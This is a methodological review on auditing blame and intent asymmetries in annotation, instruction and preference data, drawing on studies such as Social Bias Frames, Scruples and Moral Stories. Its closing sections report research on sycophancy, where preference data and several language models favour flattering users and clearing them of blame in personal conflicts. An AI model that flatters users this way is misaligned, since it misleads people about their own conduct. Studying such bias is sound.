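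The reanalysis barely changed the estimates, but the standard errors grew about 3.6 times. The two analyses therefore differ mainly in how certain the estimates are, and the reanalysis doesn't show that the groups rate alike. The 95 percent interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and half a point on a five-point scale. A study would need roughly 1,500 annotators with the same demographic mix to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. Asking the existing annotators to rate twice as many comments would shrink the standard error by less than 2 percent, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which people took part.

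Maurer and colleagues did find that older annotators' ratings rose more with the number of hateful words in a comment than younger annotators' ratings did. Their model gave each annotator an individual baseline but no individual sensitivity to hateful words (a random slope), because they considered random slopes computationally infeasible with so many predictors. People of the same age surely differ in how strongly they react to slurs, so this result too probably looks more certain than it is.

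Even a result from a large sample may not hold for other, similar annotators. When Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, an international set of toxicity ratings, into two random halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. In another dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to rate texts full of slang and misspellings as less hateful, but closer inspection suggested that the effect came from which annotators happened to receive which texts. Randomly assigning items within each group guards against this.

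### Beliefs predict labels better than demographics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked Americans about their beliefs as well as their race, gender and politics. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. The analysis averaged each person's ratings of those five posts, so it did not count repeated ratings as independent evidence. People who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative people (−0.44). Race made less difference, with Black participants rating the posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but not significantly more racist.

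The second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary annotation work. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, and the regression included an annotator term. Annotators' racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of racism for anti-Black posts, with a coefficient of −0.19, which can't be compared directly with the earlier correlations. Sap and colleagues also measured each belief with a single question this time, which would tend to weaken the association. No demographic variable appears among the significant or nearly significant results for anti-Black posts.

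Some of this predictive power is almost guaranteed, because the predictors overlap with the labels. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is likely to see less racism in a post. Maurer and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of social media comments. The best predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed, which are nearly the same judgment as the rating.

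An annotator's age or race may affect their blame labels less than whether they accept the principle, tested by Kneer and Machery, that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy. An auditor could ask annotators whether they accept it and check whether those who reject it also show a larger outcome effect.

In the studies by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than liberals did, but they rated posts written in African American English as more toxic. An auditor therefore can't assume that one political group will rate every kind of post more harshly.

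### Chatbot answers and harmful requests

Ratings of a request's harmfulness also differ little between demographic groups but a lot between individuals. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 prompts for potential harm, from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant answered each one helpfully and accurately. Ten of 13 traits significantly predicted the ratings. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Yet the traits together explained only 2.3 percent of the variation.

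Here too, the regression had a term for each prompt but none for each annotator. This could be a bigger problem than in POPQUORN because each person gave three times as many ratings. If these annotators differ from one another as much as POPQUORN's do, the correct standard errors would be about six times the reported ones, and many of the ten traits might no longer be significant.

Knowing how a person rates other prompts helps much more. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it received everyone's average ratings instead. Part of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, since the ratings of someone who rates nearly everything at 90 are easy to predict without knowing anything about their values.

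Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models on topics of their choice. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven in Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy, so chance could explain some of the regional movement. People in different regions may also have asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues therefore examined small clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers, so topic can't be the whole explanation. But the clusters had so few people that it is hard to separate the effect of religion from individual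 taste.

The choice of annotators can still matter. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of American participants, with each panel picking a favorite model for everybody. All-male panels and all-White panels tended to choose models that suited other people less well. The most popular model was the first choice in only 45 percent of the comparisons in which it would appear.

### Does the weight given to intention vary between groups?

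These datasets record offense, harm and general preference, so they show little about how annotators judge intent or assign blame. A harm rating may partly reflect what the person asking seems to be planning, but it doesn't separate that from the danger of the information.

Sang and Stanton (2021) came closer in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*. Ten experts sorted the elements of hate speech into categories, and one of the eight resulting categories was the intention behind the speech. But Sang and Stanton wrote rating-scale questions only about a post's content, target and impact. Their 170 annotators answered a few questions that touch on intention, such as whether a post "tries to damage someone's reputation", but none that measured it as a separate dimension.

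Anthropologists and psychologists have studied more directly how much weight people give to intention. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), the largest of these studies, compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. In one story, a man puts insecticide in a local water supply, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. People in Los Angeles excused the mistake almost completely, while people in some of the other societies judged it nearly as harshly as deliberate poisoning.

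Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intention. In the ten-society experiment, the weight people gave to intention varied about as much between types of wrongdoing as between societies. For example, Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report from fieldwork in Madagascar that people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related. But they distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose.

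An apparent difference in how much intention matters to people may also be a difference in what they consider careless. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a shared well, whatever the person doing it believes. This is another reason to state the risks and precautions in test stories, and a reason to use several kinds of wrongdoing when comparing annotators from different countries.

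There is less evidence on political differences. Barrett and Saxe mention American arguments over microaggressions, in which some people think a kind intention excuses a hurtful remark and others think the speaker had a duty to know better, but they don't measure how these views differ by party. All of this research on intention relies on stories and fieldwork rather than annotation data, so we don't know whether the differences persist when people label text for a model.

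### Shared and group-specific asymmetries

A group that rates everything more harshly than another doesn't necessarily have a larger asymmetry. To test for that, the auditor has to compare the effect of the outcome in each group:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_j + \beta_2 H_i + \beta_3 G_j H_i + u_i + v_j + w_j H_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$G_j$ now marks whether annotator $j$ belongs to the second of any two groups being compared, and $H_i$ is 1 if the story ends badly and 0 if it ends well. $\beta_1$ is the difference in harshness between the groups when things end well. $\beta_2$ is the outcome effect in the first group, and $\beta_3$ is how much larger that effect is in the second group. The random slope $w_j$ lets each annotator's outcome effect differ from the group's. The auditor needs $\beta_3$, but most demographic findings on offense and harm correspond to $\beta_1$.

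If the second group makes up a share $p$ of the annotators, the average outcome effect in the data is $\beta_2 + p\beta_3$. In the invented welding example, the average was 0.8. If both groups have an effect of 0.8, every mix of annotators will produce that average. If the first group's effect is 1.2 and the second's is 0.4, an evenly split pool also produces 0.8, but a pool with 90 percent from the first group produces 1.12. No mix of these two groups can bring the average below 0.4. Methods that preserve minority judgments have a similar limit, because they can only preserve judgments that some annotator made.

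The side-effect asymmetry was large in every group in the German survey, so it looks largely shared despite the Iranian result, and broader recruitment is unlikely to remove it. Blame for accidents varies more between societies, so broader recruitment could make those labels harsher or more lenient. For example, a US developer that adds annotators from places where people excuse honest mistakes less readily may get harsher labels for accidents.

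Detecting a group-specific asymmetry takes more annotators than detecting a shared one. In the earlier rotation example, 28 annotators were enough to detect an average outcome effect of 0.8. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 0.8-point difference between two groups' outcome effects takes 56 annotators per group, and detecting a 0.4-point difference takes 221 per group.

Even a reliable difference between groups may come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that groups can attach different meanings to the same word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Annotators may also interpret "responsible" and "intentional" differently, especially if they are working in a second language. Filtering out inconsistent annotators won't fix this problem or remove a stable asymmetry. The auditor can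 ask a few annotators from each group to explain their ratings in their own words. If they interpreted the question differently, the developer should rewrite it before changing which annotators to recruit.

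## Looking for the asymmetries in instruction and moral-judgment datasets

An auditor often has only the finished dataset and can't test the people who labeled it. A few public datasets explicitly record judgments of intent or blame, so they are a sensible place to start. But none was built from matched scenarios, and each lacks something an auditor would need to measure an asymmetry cleanly.

### Labels for intent

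For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had workers in the US and Canada label 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with three workers per post. Workers said whether each post could offend anyone and whether it was meant to offend, the latter on a scale from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not". The two answers can differ, as when workers labeled a joke about being unable to pronounce Korean names as offensive but not meant to offend.

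Overall, 44.8 percent of the answers about offensiveness were positive, as were 43.4 percent of those about intent. Workers may have treated the two questions as nearly the same, but the totals don't show whether they gave both labels to the same posts. For posts where the three workers disagreed about offensiveness, an auditor could check whether those who saw offense also saw intent. Such a link would fit the idea that harm makes people see intent, but it would fit the reverse equally well, since people take more offense at a remark that seems deliberate.

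The wording of the intent question makes this harder to resolve. Its examples include offensive jokes, insults and profanity, which are features of the text, so a worker could answer yes on seeing a swear word without considering the writer's purpose. The form also showed the source of each post. A post's appearance on the white-supremacist forum Stormfront is good evidence about its writer, but seeing that source may also have made workers less willing to consider an innocent reading. Workers agreed about intent 75 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent if they had guessed at the same overall rate.

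Sap and colleagues cited a study of the side-effect asymmetry as an influence on their design, but their data can't show that asymmetry because nobody labeled whether the writer of a pleasant post had meant to please.

Most datasets for content moderation contain even less about intent. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 English datasets published since 2016. Twenty mentioned intent in their instructions to annotators, and 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation or the user's profile. Only eight did both, according to the review's list, so in the other 12 that mentioned intent, annotators had to judge it from the post alone. An annotator who can't see whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat or banter between friends has to guess, and an obvious basis for guessing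 is how bad the words sound.

### What "hateful" mixes together

A label such as "hateful" can describe the writer's purpose, the effect on the reader, or both. TikTok's policy, which Wang and colleagues quote, covers content that "intends to or does attack" people for traits such as race or religion. Under that rule, a malicious post that upsets nobody and a clumsy one that upsets many people can get the same label. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a dataset of explanations for offensive statements, notes that the meaning a listener receives may differ from the one the speaker intended, and gives microaggressions as an example.

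Even instructions that ask only about intent can leave the hard cases unresolved. Wang and colleagues explain that in law, either purpose or knowledge can prove intent, where knowledge means being aware that a result is likely and indifferent to it. Knobe's chairman has knowledge but not purpose. An annotator who applies the legal test will say he intended the harm, while one who takes "intent" to mean purpose will say he didn't. The same test implies that the chairman who helps the environment intended to help, though most people don't answer that way.

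An annotation scheme can also build the outcome effect into its definition of intent. Sharma, Agrawal and Shrivastava (2018), in *Degree based Classification of Harmful Speech using Twitter Data*, sorted 9,064 harmful tweets into three classes by "degree of hateful intent". They told annotators to think about the speaker's intent rather than individual words. But tweets in the top class incite violence, while those in the middle class hurt people's feelings without provoking a violent response. Two equally malicious tweets could therefore be put in different classes because one is more likely to provoke violence. An outcome effect found in these labels would come at least partly from the guidelines.

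The mixture matters more once a developer turns labels into written answers. Suppose annotators marked a comment "hateful" because it hurt people, and the developer converts the label into "This comment is hateful because the writer wants to demean immigrants." The developer has turned a judgment about the comment's effect into a claim about the writer's purpose. Moderation datasets have no label for accidental kindness, so the only intentions this conversion adds are bad ones.

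### Verdicts from a forum

The largest public record of everyday blame comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 verdicts on them. In a sample of the data, 54.4 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, 29.8 percent blamed the author, 8.9 percent blamed nobody and 4.8 percent blamed everybody. The rest asked for more information. Half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer, while some have thousands.

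The verdicts record blame but not whether the voter thought the act was intentional. An auditor can see how blame varies with the features of a story, but can't separate a judgment about intent from one about the damage.

The dataset allows one crude test for an outcome effect, because each story has a tag showing whether the author has done the thing or is only considering it. If voters blame authors less for acts that haven't happened yet, the missing outcome might be the reason. But people who ask before acting may be more considerate, and voters may be gentler with someone they can still talk out of it.

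Lourie and colleagues also took short descriptions of actions from the story titles, paired them at random, and had at least five workers choose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. Actions built around "ruining" were the less ethical choice 92 times and the more ethical choice 18 times, and for "causing" the counts were 57 and 11. Both verbs name a result and leave the person's purpose open, yet actions described with them were judged less ethical a larger share of the time than those with "lying" (132 against 48) or "stealing" (60 against 22). This pattern fits an outcome effect but is weak evidence for one, because people may say "ruining" mostly about serious damage, and actions described with "excluding", which is usually deliberate, were judged less ethical an even larger share of the time (28 against 4).

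In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) studied how the poster's wording relates to the verdict in 32,696 later posts from the same forum. They used logistic regression to predict whether voters would blame the poster, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of blame rise with the feature, and one below 1 means they fall.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio for blaming the author |
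|---|---|
| Author appears as the one acting | 1.93 |
| Author appears as the one acted upon | 0.53 |
| Sad words describe the author | 0.31 |
| Overall tone is negative | 3.18 |

The features have different scales, so their coefficients can't be ranked by size. The model also predicted only moderately well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. An author who did nothing wrong has fewer actions of their own to report, so writing as a victim may reflect the facts rather than help the author escape blame. Xi and Singh say that their coefficients are not causal effects.

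They tested gender and age separately, because many posts state neither. Voters blamed men more often than women, whether the man was telling the story or appearing in it, though the association was small. They found an association between age and blame among authors aged 15 to 45 but not among those aged 46 to 55. However, the oldest group had only 136 posts, and its effect size (0.15) was the same as that of the youngest group, which had 3,554, so the test was probably too small to detect an association.

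Voters choose which stories to judge, and nobody knows their demographics. They can also read other people's verdicts first, so their votes are not all independent. Xi and Singh kept only posts with at least 50 direct comments and a majority that matched the forum's official verdict, then dropped those in which everyone or nobody was to blame. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the close cases, where the outcome might have changed the verdict.

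A bigger problem with the stories is that only one side tells them. Voters blame the other party almost twice as often as the author. That could be because authors leave out their own faults, because voters sympathize with whoever is telling the story, or because people who worry about having done wrong are often innocent. An auditor also needs to compare conduct that caused harm with the same conduct when it caused none, but the harmless cases don't get posted. Someone whose careless driving wrecked a friend's car may well ask the forum for a verdict, but someone who drove just as carelessly and got home safely has no conflict to write about.

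### Stories with separate parts

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) turns situations like these into general rules. Workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations, about 30,000 of them titles from r/AmITheAsshole, and wrote the social rules that came to mind. "Punching a friend who stole from me", for instance, led to both "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". Workers then labeled the 292,000 rules for features such as how good or bad the action is, how many people would agree, whether it is legal and how much social pressure surrounds it.

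None of the labels records intent or outcome. The "agency" label only separates things people do from things they experience, such as losing a relative. An auditor can measure how strongly workers condemned some actions and approved of others, but the good and bad actions aren't matched, so this isn't a fair test of the blame-praise asymmetry. The text of the rules may be more useful, because an auditor could search it for phrases such as "by accident" and "even if you didn't mean to" and read how workers treated them.

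*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to what an auditor wants. Workers took a rule from *Social Chemistry 101* and wrote seven sentences: the rule, a situation, a person's intention, an action that follows the rule, an action that breaks it, and the consequence of each action. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on a leash for an hour and she flops on the floor exhausted, or lets her run free and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

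Each of the 12,000 stories in Moral Stories pairs a moral action with an immoral one that serves the same intention, so intention can't explain why one is worse. But the moral action nearly always ends well and the immoral one badly. Emelin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of action apart. It was right 79 to 84 percent of the time given only the action, depending on how they split the data, and 98 to 99 percent given the consequence too. They concluded that the classifier could solve the task by checking whether the ending was pleasant.

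A model tuned on these stories could learn the same shortcut and treat an act as bad because it ended badly. This could happen even if no annotator showed an outcome effect. Each worker only had to write a plausible story, and Emelin and colleagues point out that good acts mostly have good consequences in real life.

Because the actions and endings are in separate sentences, an auditor can fix the design by giving James's leashed walk a bad ending and his unleashed walk a good one. Some of the new endings will need rewriting to make sense. New annotators can then rate all four combinations of action and ending, with each person seeing only one version of a story.

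| Dataset | What people judged or wrote | What an auditor can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | Whether a post is offensive and meant to offend | Whether people who see offense also see intent | Posts with good effects |
| Scruples | Who is in the wrong | How blame varies with the story | Ratings of intent, matched endings |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of conduct | Strength of approval and disapproval | Labels for intent and outcome |
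| Moral Stories | An intention, two actions and their consequences | Outcome effect, after swapping endings and collecting ratings | Bad acts that end well |

These datasets are not independent. The rules in *Social Chemistry 101* are based partly on titles from r/AmITheAsshole, and workers used those rules to write *Moral Stories*. A habit among the forum's users could therefore appear in all three sources, and it should not be counted as three separate findings.

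### Have these datasets reached instruction collections?

Developers build large public instruction collections partly by rewriting existing labeled datasets as tasks, so any of these four datasets could be in one. Their own papers don't show whether they are, because all four predate the large collections. One collection of 1,616 tasks has categories for ethics classification and stereotype detection, but the category names don't identify the source datasets. An auditor has to check each task's source, which is easy when the collection stores a task name with every example.

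If one of the datasets is there, the auditor should also check what information the conversion kept. A *Scruples* story comes with a count of votes for each verdict, but a task built around the question "Who is in the wrong?" may include only the winning verdict. A story with a five-to-four vote then looks as clear-cut as a unanimous one.

### Coding ordinary instruction data

Most instruction data has no labels for blame or intent. But when people ask why a colleague missed a deadline or whether a historical figure meant to start a war, the answers contain judgments that an auditor can identify by hand.

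The first step is to find answers that explain someone's conduct. Searching for words such as "deliberately", "accident", "fault", "careless" and "credit" will find many of them. Reading a random sample of the remaining answers shows how many the search missed, and whether it missed more answers about helpful conduct than about harmful conduct, which is a real risk because people have more everyday words for blame than for praise.

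For each example, coders then separately record what the prompt shows about the person's aim and knowledge, whether the result was harmful or helpful, whether the answer calls the result intentional, and whether it blames or praises the person. Intent and blame need separate codes because an answer can read "She didn't mean to, but it was still her fault." The coders may have the same asymmetries they are looking for, so the auditor should, where possible, hide the result from whoever codes the person's aim and knowledge. A second coder should repeat some of the work.

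Suppose coders find 200 answers about harmful results and 200 about helpful ones. These counts are invented:

| What the prompt shows | Harmful results that the answer calls intentional | Helpful results that the answer calls intentional |
|---|---|---|
| The person aimed at the result | 38 of 40 (95%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| The person foresaw it but didn't aim at it | 42 of 60 (70%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
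| The person didn't foresee it | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All cases | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 126 of 200 (63%) |

Among people who foresaw the result without aiming at it, as both chairmen did, harmful results are called intentional in the answers more often than helpful ones, by 45 points (95 percent interval about 27 to 63). The bottom row appears to show the opposite of this Knobe effect, with helpful results called intentional more often, because the people's conduct differed. Most of those who helped were trying to, while half of those who did harm had no idea it would happen.

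To get a single figure that allows for the difference in conduct, the auditor can compare like with like and then average:

$$D = \sum_k w_k\,(h_k - b_k)$$

Here $h_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of harmful and helpful results that the answers call intentional in row $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of harmful cases that fall in that row. With these counts,

$$D = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.135$$

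Harmful results are called intentional in the answers 13.5 points more often than helpful results would be with the same mix of aims and knowledge. In the raw comparison, helpful results were called intentional 20.5 points more often. A raw comparison can also make harm look more intentional than help when every answer is fair, as it would in a dataset full of crime stories and lucky discoveries.

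Only 100 of the 400 coded answers in this example carry any information about the asymmetry, so a real audit may need to code thousands. When a prompt leaves out what the person knew, as many do, coders should mark it as unclear rather than guess, because people tend to assume more carelessness when things end badly. Coders should also note when the wording of a prompt already favors one judgment. Someone who asks "Why did my brother sabotage my wedding?" already assumes the brother acted intentionally, and an answer that accepts this assumption may reflect only a wish to please.

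The same table works for blame if the auditor replaces the share of answers that call the result intentional with the share that blame the person. To look for an outcome effect, however, the auditor has to compare careless acts that caused harm with equally careless acts that did not. The harmless cases will be scarce, as they are on the forum, because people seldom ask for an explanation when nothing went wrong.

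Finally, coders should record who wrote each answer, where that information is available. Models now write many of the answers in instruction data, and they may reproduce a human asymmetry because they learned from human text. A separate table for the human-written answers shows whether the people who wrote them share the asymmetry. If it appears only in the model-written answers, retraining the annotators won't remove it.

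## Looking for the asymmetries in preference pairs

A preference pair records which answer an annotator chose, but not why. A user might ask why a colleague left her name off a report. One answer suggests that he wanted the credit, and the other that he forgot. An annotator who picks the first may believe the accusation, or may just have liked the answer's length or sympathetic tone.

An auditor can label the traits of answers in existing pairs and check which ones predict the preferred answer, or write new pairs whose answers differ only in the blame or intent they attribute. No published study seems to have used either method to measure the side-effect asymmetry or the outcome effect. The closest work is on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because flattering someone in a conflict usually means clearing them of blame.

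### Coding the answers

Coders mark each answer for traits such as blaming someone, assuming bad intent, excusing someone or validating the user's feelings. For each trait $i$, $\phi_i$ is 1 if only answer A has it, −1 if only answer B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. A logistic regression then predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

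This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each reward written as a weighted sum of traits. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is how much trait $i$ adds to an answer's reward when the other coded traits are equal.

Take 1,000 invented pairs in which exactly one answer blames the colleague. Annotators chose the blaming answer 600 times, so with blame as the only trait, the coefficient is ln(600/400) = 0.41. But blaming answers also tended to be longer:

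| | Pairs | Blaming answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming answer is longer | 800 | 520 (65%) |
| Blaming answer is shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

Adding length to the regression gives two equations:

$$\alpha_{\text{blame}} + \alpha_{\text{length}} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62 \qquad \alpha_{\text{blame}} - \alpha_{\text{length}} = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.41$$

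The solution gives a coefficient of 0.11 for blame and 0.51 for length. Since σ(0.11) is about 0.53, an answer that assigns blame would beat an equally long one that doesn't 53 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 57 percent. Most of the apparent preference for blame was therefore due to answer length.

Adjusting for length can also overcorrect. If the blaming answers are longer because they lay out the case against the colleague, the adjustment removes part of the accusation's effect. The auditor should report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

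A coefficient's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. A coefficient of 0.41 raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent, but one of 90 percent only to 93 percent.

A preference for blame is not yet an asymmetry. To find the side-effect asymmetry, the auditor has to let the coefficient vary with the prompt:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\alpha_1 \phi + \alpha_2 H \phi + \dots\right)$$

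Here $\phi$ marks which answer calls the side effect intentional, and $H$ is 1 if the side effect was harmful and 0 if it was helpful. $H$ has no term of its own because it is the same for both answers and cancels. $\alpha_1$ is the preference for "intentional" when the side effect is helpful, and $\alpha_2$ is how much stronger that preference becomes when the side effect is harmful. For the outcome effect, $\phi$ marks blame and $H$ marks a bad ending. As with instruction data, coders also need to record the person's aim and knowledge.

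### Tone is harder to code than length

Counting words isn't enough to measure tone, so a person or a language model has to judge it. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to code answers for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, giving indirect advice, and accepting the user's framing of the situation. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human coders on 83 to 88 percent of examples, depending on the kind of sycophancy.

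Those codes can still mislead an auditor studying blame. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, notes that the validation coder responds to any acknowledgment of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. "I can see why that hurt, but he probably forgot" could therefore get the same validation code as an answer that condemns the colleague.

The coder may also mistake whom an answer validates. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found answers coded as validating the user when they had validated someone else in the story, and Cheng and colleagues noticed similar errors. This mistake can reverse the result for blame, because an answer that excuses the colleague would count as taking the user's side. Coders should record whom each answer blames, excuses or validates, and the auditor should check a sample by hand.

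### Writing matched answers

The auditor can avoid most of these confounds by writing two answers that are identical except for the attribution. Both could retell a story about a side effect in the same words, but one would conclude that the manager caused it intentionally and the other that she didn't. One group of annotators chooses between the answers for the harmful version of the story and another group for the helpful version, with the order randomized.

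If 66 of 100 annotators choose "intentional" for the harmful version and 40 of another 100 choose it for the helpful one, the asymmetry is 26 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 39. In the regression above, $\alpha_2$ would be 1.07.

This design shows whether annotators have the preference, but it probably exaggerates how much the preference matters in ordinary work. Annotators who see two nearly identical answers have nothing else to judge. In a normal pair, they may barely notice the attribution. To reduce this problem, the auditor can add neutral detail to one answer, chosen at random, and mix these pairs in with ordinary ones. The auditor can then see whether annotators still choose the attribution they favor when it is in the shorter answer.

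### What existing preference data shows

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied the coding method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's published collection of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 coded the pairs for 23 traits, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these traits correctly predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

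Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer was chosen, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted better. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. But agreement with the user didn't decide the choice, since no single trait shifted the probability by more than about 6 points. A shift from 50 to 56 percent corresponds to a logistic coefficient of 0.24.

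Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out parts of the data and then individual traits, and found similar trends. Dropping known traits gives some idea of how much a missing one could matter, but it can't rule out a confounder that nobody coded. None of the traits concerned blame or intent, and the analysis captured length only indirectly, through questions about how concise and thorough an answer was. An auditor could add the missing traits and rerun the analysis.

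Automatic methods don't need a list of traits in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break the numerical representation of a text into a small number of active features that a person can often describe in words. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* uses the same approach and gives the example feature "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Across six datasets, five to ten such features accounted for much of the signal in annotators' choices.

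These methods could find a preference for blame that nobody thought to look for. They could also miss one, because few prompts ask about anyone's conduct, and a trait that strongly affects choices on those prompts may explain almost nothing across the whole dataset. It would be better to run the extraction only on prompts about conduct, and separately for good and bad outcomes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators express. If the two answers in a pair nearly always agree about who is to blame, the choices can't reveal an asymmetry even if every annotator has one.

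The *ELEPHANT* analysis is closer to questions of blame because it includes requests for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and dispreferred answers to about 1,400 such requests from three datasets. Preferred answers validated the user more often (38 percent, against 33 percent of dispreferred answers) and were more often indirect (58 against 54 percent), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

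A five-point gap in validation can mean different win rates for validating answers, depending on how many pairs differ in validation. If a quarter of pairs differ, the validating answer wins 60 percent of those pairs; if 45 percent differ, it wins about 56 percent. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length or other traits.

In 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, preferred and dispreferred answers accepted the user's framing equally often, about 55 percent of the time. But this average combined two opposite patterns:

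| Trait | "Harmless" subset, preferred vs. dispreferred | "Helpful" subset, preferred vs. dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 6% vs. 4% | 4% vs. 4% |
| Gives indirect advice | 49% vs. 31% | 45% vs. 51% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 31% vs. 49% | 79% vs. 60% |

Cheng and colleagues think refusals explain the framing result in the harmless subset, where annotators often preferred answers that refused dangerous requests. The helpful subset is more relevant to blame. Someone asking how to deal with a coworker who reported them to HR may assume the report was malicious, and an answer that accepts this framing repeats the accusation. But the subset covers all kinds of requests, so the 19-point gap doesn't show that annotators favor accusations in particular.

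### When the user is wrong about a moral question

Agreeing with a user is only a problem if the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, then score how agreeable each answer was from 0 to 6. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

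| Dataset | Who chose between answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters clearly favored answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims.

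This is the closest published evidence on blame in preference pairs, but it doesn't show who was blamed. Agreement with a user can clear the user, as with "I was right to read her diary", or blame someone else, as with "He forgot my birthday to punish me". The contrast between datasets may reflect the annotators' roles, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

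### Judging advice about one's own conduct

In most psychology experiments on blame, people judge a stranger. Chatbot users, however, often ask about their own quarrels. People tend to attribute their own bad behavior to circumstances and other people's to character or intentions, which psychologists call the actor-observer difference. Someone who would blame a stranger harshly may therefore prefer a lenient answer about their own conduct.

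Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how lenient models are. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose author the forum had blamed. On average, the models cleared the author in 51 percent of cases. On a separate set of statements describing problematic conduct, such as deception or harm to a relationship, the models endorsed the user's action in 47 percent of their clear verdicts.

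The 51 percent figure doesn't by itself prove a bias toward leniency. The forum had blamed the author of every post, so a model that disagreed with it at random could err only by being too lenient. In a better test from *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose authors the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. On average, the 11 models cleared 62 percent of the wrongdoers narrating the new versions but blamed only 19 percent of the original authors. They cleared both sides in 48 percent of conflicts. Random disagreement can't easily explain such a lopsided pattern, though GPT-4o may have made the wrongdoers sound more reasonable than they would have in their own words.

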